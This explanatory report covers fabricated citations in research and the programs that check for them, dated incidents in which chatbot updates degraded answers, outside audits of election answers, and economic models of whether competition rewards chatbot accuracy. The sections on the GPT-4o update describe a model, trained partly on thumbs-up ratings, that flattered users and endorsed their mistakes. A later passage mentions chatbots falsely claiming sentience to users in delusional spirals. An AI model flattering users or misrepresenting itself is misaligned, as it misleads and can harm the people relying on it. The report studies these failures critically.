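The second study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. The researchers measured how many cited titles had no match in scholarly databases before chatbots became common and treated the increase since then as hallucinations, without judging whether any particular reference was fake. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025. By August of that year, hallucinations made up an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

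Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the hallucinated references sent to arXiv get past its moderators. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they presumably stop most of the others by rejecting poor papers for different reasons. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Journals therefore removed at most 15%, and probably fewer, since authors sometimes cut a passage for reasons unrelated to its references.

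The two studies give very different rates of fabricated references in biomedical papers. The Lancet figures from Topaz's team work out to roughly 0.008% of references in 2025, assuming that affected papers averaged as many fabricated references that year as they did across the whole study. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is more than 30 times as high. They estimate that PubMed Central had 8,140 hallucinated references for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers.

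Much of the gap probably comes from what each team's method could detect. Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that Topaz's team verified only references with an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), which left out about 23% of the total. Invented references may be especially common among the references left out. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated how many of its flagged references were truly fabricated but not how many fabrications it missed, so its count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' method can detect fakes that have no identifier, but it would also count any other increase in unmatched titles, such as one caused by authors citing more obscure material.

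### False alarms

The checking software can also produce wrong estimates. İlter (2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*) reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader's question prompted him to recheck, he replaced the paper in November with a version that put the rate of fabricated references at 0.14% (13 of 9,012).

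The first version read the references from PDF files, where spaces and line breaks often go missing. The program ran DOIs together with the text that followed them, so real identifiers looked invented. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter's second audit used the authors' original files, never treated a failed search as proof that a work didn't exist, and ended with a manual check.

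The original audit had labeled 939 citations as phantoms. İlter traced 731 of them to entries in the authors' files, and none of those was a fabrication. Most of the actual fabrications were in papers that his first program had failed to read. The program had flagged hundreds of real references and apparently found no fake ones, which is a worse mistake than exaggerating the number of fabrications by a factor of about 120.

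Manual checks also reduced the count of suspected fabrications in research on computing education. For *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched by hand for each of 464 suspicious references and removed those that turned out to be real. At one of the conferences they covered, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, they confirmed 3 fabricated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. In a related check of author names, the most common problem was an error in the publisher's own record of a reference that was correct in the printed paper.

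Badalova and Mayr tested five checking programs on 104 references, of which they had found 33 to be hallucinated or otherwise faulty.

| Program | Faulty references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker caught nearly every fake reference but also flagged half of the valid ones. At that rate, if an editor ran it on 1,000 references, ten of them fake, it would flag about 500 valid references along with the ten fakes, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

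RefChecker can't have performed that badly in the conference audit by Russinovich and colleagues. If it had flagged half of all sound references, almost every paper would have had two or more suspicious ones, and only about one in twenty did. Russinovich and colleagues counted only works that don't exist and seriously wrong author lists, while Badalova and Mayr's test also included faults such as wrong venues and broken identifiers. The false-alarm rate evidently depends as much on what a user sets the program to flag and on the quality of the file as on the program itself.

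### Few corrections and no agreed penalty

Finding a fabricated reference seldom leads to a correction. Topaz told ThePrint that when his team carried out its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. Only about 45 had received a correction, retraction or other response.

The published figures don't include how long those 45 responses took, and an average wouldn't help much in estimating the delay for the other papers. The dates do give a rough minimum for many of them. If the papers in the audit were spread evenly over the period, about 280 of the affected ones came out in 2023. Even if all 45 responses concerned papers from that year, well over 200 had gone uncorrected for more than two years. In *Mata*, less than four months passed between the filing and the fine.

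The comparison is a little unfair to publishers, because they can't correct an error that nobody has reported, and probably nobody had detected the errors in most of these papers before the audit. A better test would be how many of the papers they correct in the year after the audit.

Editors also disagree about how to correct these papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that one hallucinated reference should be enough for a retraction, since authors are responsible for everything in a paper and the threat would make them check. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the fake sources, such as one with 18 apparent fabrications among its 30 references. Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two apparent fabrications.

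Topaz's rule is more proportionate when the fake reference is incidental, because retracting a sound clinical trial over a bad reference in its introduction would also remove good evidence. But a fabricated reference shows that the authors cited at least one source they hadn't read, which is a reason to check the others before settling for a correction.

### Automatic checks and harder errors

Courts have mostly responded by telling people to check their citations. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning on any ruling that discusses a fake case and try not to link the fake citation to anything. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson propose that courts also screen documents when people file them and that all rulings be free to access, since a person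 without a subscription may have no way to verify a case.

The organizers of ACL 2026, a conference on language processing, checked the final versions of accepted papers and found non-existent references in more than 100. Researchers who use hallucinated references now face a ban from arXiv, according to a *Nature* report cited by Badalova and Mayr. The publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers back to their authors if they contain worrying references, and usually rejects papers with more than a few. PLOS, another publisher, was still "exploring options" for checking every paper.

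Automatic checks largely remove the incentive problem because they cost so little that it hardly matters who benefits. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost at about four cents a paper. Checking all 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS would have cost roughly $210, though people would still have to review the flagged references.

Checks for fabricated citations may become less dependable. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that match no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them. A program that accepts such a listing as proof that the work exists will miss the fabrication when another paper cites it. Real details can also make a fabricated reference harder to detect. Nine of İlter's 13 fabricated references mixed details of real works with invented ones, and two of those nine gave the correct arXiv number of the real paper, so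 looking up the number would have seemed to confirm them.

Several researchers expect the larger problem to be real sources that don't support what an author says about them. Zhao and colleagues call this more common than invented titles, and Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are only the "tip of the iceberg". Neither has measured whether these harder-to-catch errors are increasing. If software removes invented references and nothing else changes, they will make up a larger share of the remaining errors even though their number is the same.

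The checks would make things worse only if people responded by replacing an obvious error with a hidden one. That has happened at least once. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases, all of which were real, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. A scientist whose software flags an invented reference can similarly replace it with a real paper on the same subject without reading it. The new reference would pass every automatic check, and reviewers would lose the clearest sign that the author hadn't read the source.

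## How chatbot companies find out that answers have gone wrong

A wrong answer in a private chat stays hidden unless the user reports it, whereas any reader of a published paper can look up a fabricated citation. The company that runs the chatbot can't easily read the chats either, partly because there are so many. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Privacy rules at Anthropic, which makes Claude, also limit when engineers may look at conversations, especially unreported ones, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Companies therefore depend on less direct signs of errors.

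| Channel | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (thumbs up or down) | Answers that users dislike | Errors that users like or don't notice |
| Complaints | Symptoms that nobody thought to test for | Users who leave quietly, and usually the cause |
| Monitoring of live use | Crashes, delays, changes in what people ask | Whether a fluent answer is true |
| Internal tests | Known kinds of failure, before release | Failures without a test, or that occur only in the public product |
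| Outside audits | Wrong answers that no user has reported | Private chats, and the cause of an error |

Monitoring can show what people ask a chatbot about without revealing whether its answers are right. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes sorting 250,000 conversations from a single week by subject, of which about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. To find answers that gave the wrong election deadline, for example, Anthropic would also have needed the correct deadline for each voter's state.

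### Three cases with dates

OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated accounts of three episodes in which a change made their chatbots worse. Each of Anthropic's two episodes involved three overlapping faults. A dash means the company gives no separate date.

| Fault | Began | First complaints | Investigation | Fix | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, 2025** | | | | | |
| Flattery | 25 April | By 27 April | 26–27 April | Rollback from 28 April | 3 |
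| **Claude, 2025** | | | | | |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Early August | Late August | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August | – | Late August | 2 September | 8 |
| Likeliest word dropped | 25–26 August | – | Late August | 4–12 September | 9–18 |
| **Claude Code, 2026** | | | | | |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | Soon after | Early March | 7 April | 34 |
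| Reasoning lost after a break | 26 March | – | – | 10 April | 15 |
| Limit on answer length | 16 April | – | – | 20 April | 4 |

The "Fix" column gives the date the company first deployed a repair, which did not always reach everyone at once. Anthropic's repair for requests sent to the wrong servers took until 16 September to reach all users of its own products, and customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service were still waiting when Anthropic published its account.

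### When users like the fault

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, watched user feedback and internal signals for two days, and had concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

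Before the release, expert testers who chatted with the new version raised a doubt, saying that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, although none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

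Their approval was weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the update partly to win it. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also like to be agreed with. In Huang's chat logs, users objected more often when the chatbot rightly disagreed with them than when it wrongly agreed. A model trained to avoid such objections would score higher by endorsing users' mistakes.

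OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, so they may not have been the only cause.

Like the training, the A/B test counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was prone to miss the same errors and added little as a second check. The expert testers were a more independent check, and OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over doubts like theirs even when the A/B results are good.

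Ratings also come too early to reflect some faults. A user may like a compliment at first but find it tiresome within days. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

### A month of misrouted requests

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations, where the answers were worse. Users complained within days, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August a change in how the company spread work across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to what had seemed a routine change.

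After one message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some users got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

By late August two other bugs were producing different symptoms. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Engineers had exposed the second bug by removing a workaround from December 2024, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

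Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company took eight days to fix the stray characters, such as Thai words in English sentences, and 30 days to fix the misrouting. Stray characters are much easier to recognise as a fault than slightly worse answers, but Anthropic was already investigating by the end of August, so the comparison doesn't show how much visibility mattered.

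### Why a small fault hides

A fault in 0.8% of requests might barely change the number of complaints. Anthropic hasn't published its complaint rates, but suppose 1% of normal answers and 5% of faulty ones draw a complaint. With no fault, 100,000 requests would bring about 1,000 complaints, and that number would typically vary by about 31 through chance alone. The fault would add 32 complaints, which is about the same as the chance variation.

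Let b be the complaint rate for normal answers, a the rate for faulty ones, and s the share of requests with the fault. If the company knows b exactly, the number of requests it needs in order to detect the fault reliably is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × b(1 − b) / (s(a − b))².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests, counting both unusual rises and unusual falls. The 0.84 gives the company an 80% chance of detecting a fault of that size. A fault in 0.8% of requests takes roughly 760,000 requests to detect, and a fault in 16% takes about 1,900. The second fault is 20 times as common but takes one four-hundredth as many requests to detect, because the formula squares the share.

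A service with millions of users could receive 760,000 requests quickly, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a delay of weeks. The harder problem is that no company knows exactly how many complaints it would have had without the fault, because new users arrive, school holidays change what people ask, and a popular post claiming the model has got worse may prompt others to complain.

If this drift typically moves the normal complaint rate by 0.1 percentage points from week to week, it would hide the small fault, which adds only 0.032 points. Counting more requests wouldn't help, because it would make each week's measurement more precise without reducing the drift. By the same standard of reliability, the smallest fault the company could detect would affect about 7% of requests, so it could still detect the 16% fault.

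Comparing requests from the same day avoids most of this problem, because drift affects the whole service at once. At the assumed rates, about 280 requests from the wrong servers and 280 from the right ones would be enough to detect the fault. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests produces 280 faulty ones in every 35,000. But the company has to think of sorting complaints by server, and if it tries 100 ways of sorting them, such as by region, device or language, it should expect about five to look suspicious by chance. It would also need more requests if the same affected users complained repeatedly. Anthropic writes that it "lacked a clear way to connect" the online reports to its recent changes.

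### Faults that employees didn't encounter

Anthropic promised in 2025 to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on its live systems. When complaints about Claude Code began in March 2026, the company could immediately rule out its servers as the cause, perhaps because of those tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the faults to the software around the model.

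The first was a deliberate change. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long periods of reasoning had made Claude Code appear frozen. Its tests had found only a slight loss of quality. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to find. Most people still kept the default, and Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April. Anthropic already knew about the change, so much of the 34-day delay came from deciding that it was a mistake.

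The second fault was a bug in code meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. The code instead kept deleting it at every turn after that, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic did not catch the bug in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test or employees' own use. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal only, made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

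Some customers normally worked by reopening old sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case". Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones, and he had 11 of them open as he wrote. Employees' use of a product is a good test only if they use the same version as customers, in the same way. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version.

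The third fault came from an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of tests had found no harm, but performance later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set. A drop that small is easy to miss. If the instruction lowers the share of tasks a model solves from 70% to 67%, a company that tests each version on different tasks needs about 3,800 tasks per version to detect the difference by the standard used above. Testing both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number.

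Some customers gathered their own evidence. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms fit the faults the company found. Other users felt "gaslit" because the company's first response had implied that nothing was wrong. One pointed out that people notice a decline when they work with Claude directly, but in an automated process it can go unnoticed until three tasks later. Complaints therefore undercount faults in automated work, where nobody may be reading the answers.

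### Errors that were always there

All seven of these faults began on a particular day and changed how the chatbot behaved for many people. Users could compare its new behavior with the old, and the company could undo a recent change. Neither is usually possible with an ordinary factual error, such as the wrong ropeway time that stranded two hikers in Japan. The chatbot may have given the same wrong time since its release, so any complaints about it are already part of the normal complaint rate, and the previous version may be no better.

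Suppose 200 people a year ask for that time and all get the wrong answer. At the assumed 5% complaint rate, ten of them would complain that year, and their complaints would be mixed in with complaints about everything else. A thumbs-down with no comment wouldn't show which line of a travel plan was wrong. Some of the 200 might give the plan a thumbs-up, because they would rate it before reaching the closed station.

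Companies also test for factual errors in general. But at the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, and a poor result did not directly block a release. It has since committed to treating hallucination as a possible reason to block one. These tests estimate how often a model is wrong on a sample of questions, so they can show that a new version invents more facts without checking what it says about the ropeway.

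### An outside audit of voting answers

Testers who know the right answers can find factual errors without waiting for users to complain. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search. The questions came from Google's search suggestions and covered candidates, policies and voting rules in 63 close races. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

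Error rates differed widely between products. Claude was wrong or out of date in one in three answers about voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. People may ask chatbots different questions from the ones they type into Google, so voters may have seen errors at different rates.

An audit run through a developer interface may find a different error rate from the one the public encounters in the chatbot. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* describes sometimes large differences between public chatbots and the developer interfaces to the same models. These differences arise because companies add safeguards to the chatbots.

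Anthropic could hardly have found Claude's errors about voting from complaint totals. Even if every election conversation in its sample had been about how to vote, and a third of them had contained a wrong answer, the errors would have affected only about 0.17% of all conversations. By the earlier formula, detecting them would take about 17 million conversations. Even that figure assumes that 5% of misinformed voters complain, and many would not know that the answer they got was wrong.

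*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a separate test in which The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at an address in every American county. The chatbots left out the congressional district 48% of the time and named the wrong one in 22% of the remaining guides, or about 11% of all guides. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually didn't name one.

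This audit led to some quick changes. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors, and it stopped the assistant from making voter guides. ChatGPT appeared to respond differently after the Post contacted OpenAI. Microsoft said it was looking into the results, while Google described its existing safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, which compiles voting information with election officials. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), this information covers registration, deadlines, polling places and other voting requirements. It could correct many of the errors the nonprofit found in its audit but may do little to correct the wrong districts and candidates that the Post found.

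Some of those errors came from other websites. ChatGPT gave the wrong district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, repeating an error from myvotega.com, a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The man who runs the site was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it and has since corrected the page. A chatbot that looks up the page again can now find the right district without any change to the model.

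## Whether markets reward accurate chatbots

Audits, tests and repairs cost a chatbot company money, so how hard it looks for errors depends partly on what it gains by removing them. In many markets, a seller gains by keeping customers who would leave if its product failed. But customers can leave over poor quality only if they can recognise it.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify products by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good*, such as a coat, before paying for it, and an *experience good*, such as a restaurant meal, after using it. They cannot fully judge a *credence good* even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, because a driver whose car runs again may never learn whether it needed the new part.

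A chatbot has features of all three types of good. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a theoretical paper on competition between AI companies, points out that users can usually observe price, interface and speed, but often not reliability or the harm an error later causes. Which type a chatbot most resembles also depends on the task.

| Request | When the user can judge the answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
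| Names for a café | On reading the list | Search |
| A baking time | When the cake comes out | Experience |
| Code with tests | When the tests run, for the cases they cover | Experience; credence for other cases |
| Summary of an unread document | Perhaps never | Credence |
| Investment advice | Years later, when luck obscures the result | Mostly credence |

The same answer can belong to different types for different people. A client has to trust a chatbot's legal citations, while an opposing lawyer can look them up before replying.

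A chatbot company usually doesn't know which of its chatbot's answers are wrong, whereas a mechanic knows whether a car needed a repair. But the company knows better than its customers how often the chatbot fails on the company's own tests.

### The argument for market discipline

The argument that competition will make chatbots accurate has four premises: users notice errors, blame the product for them, can switch to a better one, and do switch. If any of these is often false, companies lose fewer customers over errors. Suppose users notice 40% of errors, blame the chatbot for 80% of those, and leave after 5% of the errors they blame on it. Then the company loses a customer over only 1.6% of errors.

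Earlier experiments showed that readers miss many errors, and their judgment of an answer also depends on things unrelated to its content. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a question came up again, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which appeared gradually, and showing a stored one at once. Across 265 texts that visitors saw both ways, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the text incorrect more often when it appeared at once. Public rankings of chatbots rely on votes like these, so a company could rise in them without correcting any errors.

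Users who notice an error may blame their own question, a website that the chatbot repeated, or the business that put the chatbot on its site, even if another company made the underlying model. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of real failures, finds reputational damage to the business using the chatbot in almost 90% of cases. About a fifth of those cases had severe consequences, and the business often took the system offline. The collection draws on failures that became public, so it probably exaggerates how often an error harms anyone's reputation.

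A product can also change while its name stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an experiment in which five chatbot configurations judged the same 55 policies twice a day for 30 days. Three changes behind the scenes shifted the judgments, some for days and some permanently, with little or no sign in the interface. If accuracy shifts in the same way, a user who leaves because of last month's errors may be judging the product by a version that is no longer in use.

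### Whether users can leave, and whether they do

Switching between chatbots looks easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025. In the previous six months, 82% of the 170 who gave complete answers on this point had used at least two chatbots. They averaged 2.8. Recruitment was mainly through technology forums on Reddit, so the general public probably uses fewer.

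Hallucination was the most common complaint, appearing in 22% of replies about frustrations. ChatGPT was one of the two chatbots that drew most of those complaints, yet it scored 3.78 out of 5 for satisfaction, almost the same as Claude (3.80) and DeepSeek (3.78). ChatGPT also had the most users, so it would have drawn many complaints even with an ordinary error rate.

Awan and colleagues asked people whether they had switched chatbots and from which one, but not whether an error had prompted the switch. Of paying ChatGPT users, 20% said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25%, and another 14% said they would stop using AI tools. Those are intentions from only 69 people, and the survey included no similar question about a 25% rise in the error rate.

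People who use several chatbots can respond to an error by using the chatbot that made it for fewer tasks. After catching an invented reference, a student might take questions about sources to another chatbot but keep using the first one for editing. This puts some pressure on the company that wouldn't show up in a count of cancelled subscriptions.

Usage records show that users often leave models, but not why. OpenRouter is a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026) finds that most groups of new users there gradually stop using a model, though a few early groups stay and some users return. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds steady demand for some models that are neither the cheapest nor the best on standard tests. Users may value a kind of accuracy that the tests miss, but they may equally be loyal to a brand or to a model that works well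 with their other software.

The evidence that people react to delay is clearer. Chen and colleagues found that each doubling of the wait in a first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. In 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a router that sent some questions to slower models that reason before answering, which raised free users' use of those models from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI later stopped this routing for free users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, a person familiar with the matter said that daily use had fallen because such models can take minutes to reply. These models also cost more to run, so the fall in use may not have been the only reason for the change.

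Some users stay with a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines posts by people who wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. About 41% of the reasons they gave concerned their relationship with the model or the style and quality of its replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chat logs from people who had fallen into delusions and finds that conversations tended to continue for longer after one kind of false statement, in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These users were unusual, and the people most absorbed in a conversation may also have been the most likely to prompt such claims.

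None of this measures how many people leave because of an error, so researchers who need that number have to assume one. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026), a model of how companies should price and ration AI services, assumes that 3% to 8% of users leave for good after giving up on a request. Companies could measure the effect of errors. For example, when Anthropic's system misrouted some requests in August 2025, some customers got worse answers and others did not, largely by accident. Comparing later cancellations in the two groups would give a fair estimate of how many cancellations bad answers cause.

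Even frequent switching would not reward accuracy if users moved at random. If two equally popular and equally inaccurate chatbots each lose 5% of their users to the other every month, neither loses users overall. For competition to reward accuracy, users who switch have to end up with the more accurate chatbot more often than not.

### A model in which one error ends the relationship

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) shows how the fear of losing customers could make a seller check its answers. The sellers in the paper are AI services that buy answers from a large model and resell them.

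1. **The seller makes an offer.** It chooses which large model to use and sets a price per answer.
2. **The seller decides how much to check.** Users can't see this effort, e. It costs the seller c(e) and lowers the error rate from h₀ to h = h₀ × exp(−βe), where β measures how well checking works.
3. **The user receives the answer.** If it contains a hallucination, the user notices and leaves for good. Otherwise the user comes back.
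4. **The seller weighs the cost of checking against the income it protects.** Checking is worthwhile only if

c(e) ≤ δ × (h₀ − h) × V.

V is the value of the profit the seller expects from keeping the customer, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the seller gives to next period's income relative to this period's.

5. **Competition lowers the price, but not all the way to cost.** A customer who brings no profit isn't worth keeping, so users have to pay something extra if they want the seller to have a reason to check.

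In the paper's numerical example, h₀ is 20%, β is 0.7, δ is 0.95 and effort costs e²/8. The unit of money is the value of a right answer to a casual user. One unit of effort costs 0.125 and halves the error rate to about 10%. The seller will make that effort only if the customer is worth at least 1.3 to the seller, which requires a profit of about 0.19 on each answer.

A seller that expects no repeat business (δ = 0) does no checking. Checking and price both increase as the share of users with a lot to lose rises. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that fields such as law and medicine will get services that are checked more carefully. In their example, once about 26% of users have a lot to lose, it becomes better to pay for a large model that makes fewer errors in the first place.

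Checking levels off at about two units of effort. The paper reports an error rate below 2% at that point, but its formula gives about 5%, or 3% with the better model. Either way, some errors remain because the effort of removing them would outweigh the benefit to users.

### When users notice only some errors

Users in this model notice every hallucination and leave after the first. If they notice only a share q, the seller's condition becomes

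c(e) ≤ δ × q × (h₀ − h) × V.

The profit per answer that gives the seller a reason to check is then

c(e) × (1 − δ(1 − qh)) / (δq(h₀ − h)).

The table applies this to one unit of effort in the same example. The price covers the large model's fee of 0.05, the cost of checking and the required profit.

| Errors noticed | What the customer must be worth | Profit needed per answer | Price per answer |
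|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 6.5 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 13 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 26 | 1.43 | 1.61 |

With this much checking, an answer is worth about 0.75 on average to a casual user, after allowing for the remaining errors. If users notice only 10% of errors, the price needed to keep the seller honest is above 0.75. Users with high stakes, for whom an answer is worth about 1.71, would still pay it. The required profit rises more slowly than q falls because customers who miss errors stay longer, which makes them more valuable to the seller.

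Users notice some kinds of error more often than others, so a seller gains most by removing the errors that users notice. It gains nothing by removing errors that users don't notice, however harmful they are, so competition could improve a chatbot's apparent reliability faster than its actual reliability.

Accuracy can also weaken the incentive to stay accurate. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, describes a similar loop in markets for expert advice: customers stop checking an expert they trust, which gives the expert a reason to exploit that trust. Kim finds that customers do best when checking is neither very expensive nor free. If checking costs something, the expert has to cut the price of the expensive treatment to make a check worthwhile for the customer, whereas free checking lets the expert keep the whole gain. This applies to a single seller who charges more for some recommendations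 than for others. Most chatbots cost the same whatever they advise, so Kim's argument gives little reason to keep checks on chatbots expensive.

### Lemons and certificates

When buyers can't tell good products from bad, the bad ones can drive out the good. Economists call this a *market for lemons*, after American slang for a bad used car. Suppose a good chatbot is worth $10 a month to a buyer and a poor one $2. If half are good, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $6. A company that needs $7 a month per user to run a good chatbot then has to close it or make it worse to cut costs. Once only poor chatbots remain, buyers will pay at most $2.

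A company with a good chatbot can try to prove its quality, for example with a certificate from an independent tester. *AI as a Credence Good* models two companies that each choose between a better model, which is slower and more expensive, and a worse one. A company with the better model can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it. For some combinations of costs and the share of users who understand the certificate, both companies choose the worse model, even though people would be better off if one company chose the better one.

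A simplified example shows why. Suppose a more accurate chatbot is worth an extra $10 a year to each of a million people and costs an extra $4 a year per person to run. The certificate costs $500,000. If 5% of people understand it and pay the full $10, the company earns $300,000 after the extra running costs, which doesn't cover the certificate. If 10% understand it, the company earns $600,000, which does. If everyone understood it, the gain after paying for the certificate would be $5.5 million.

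The paper compares three policies and argues that they can't simply replace one another. Standard certificates help more users recognise quality. Minimum standards work directly but are blunt, and liability changes what a low-quality product costs the company that sells it.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a paper on AI agents that advertise their abilities to other agents, warns that certification can concentrate power in a few testers and that sellers can learn to look reliable. Quality can also drift soon after a test, so a certificate issued under a chatbot's name could remain in use after the tested version has been replaced.

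### A market with good and poor AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small lemons market for 330 people. Participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In each of ten rounds per task, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Participants earned about ten cents for each right answer and saw the result after every round.

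Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was helpful even though a third of the poor systems also had a high score. A final group of 30 also saw a rating of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty.

The middle columns below follow from the experiment's settings. The last column combines people who saw only names with people who saw accuracy labels, because the two groups handed over decisions about equally often.

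| Poor systems among the ten | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of one picked from those with a high score | Decisions people handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Most people should therefore have handed over every decision when three systems were poor and none when nine were. They did hand over fewer decisions when more systems were poor, but the difference was much too small. They overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates hardly improved over thirty rounds of feedback.

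Accuracy labels helped people choose better systems but did not help them decide better when to use one. The labels added about 1.2 correct answers per ten rounds when three systems were poor and 0.8 when six were. With nine poor systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

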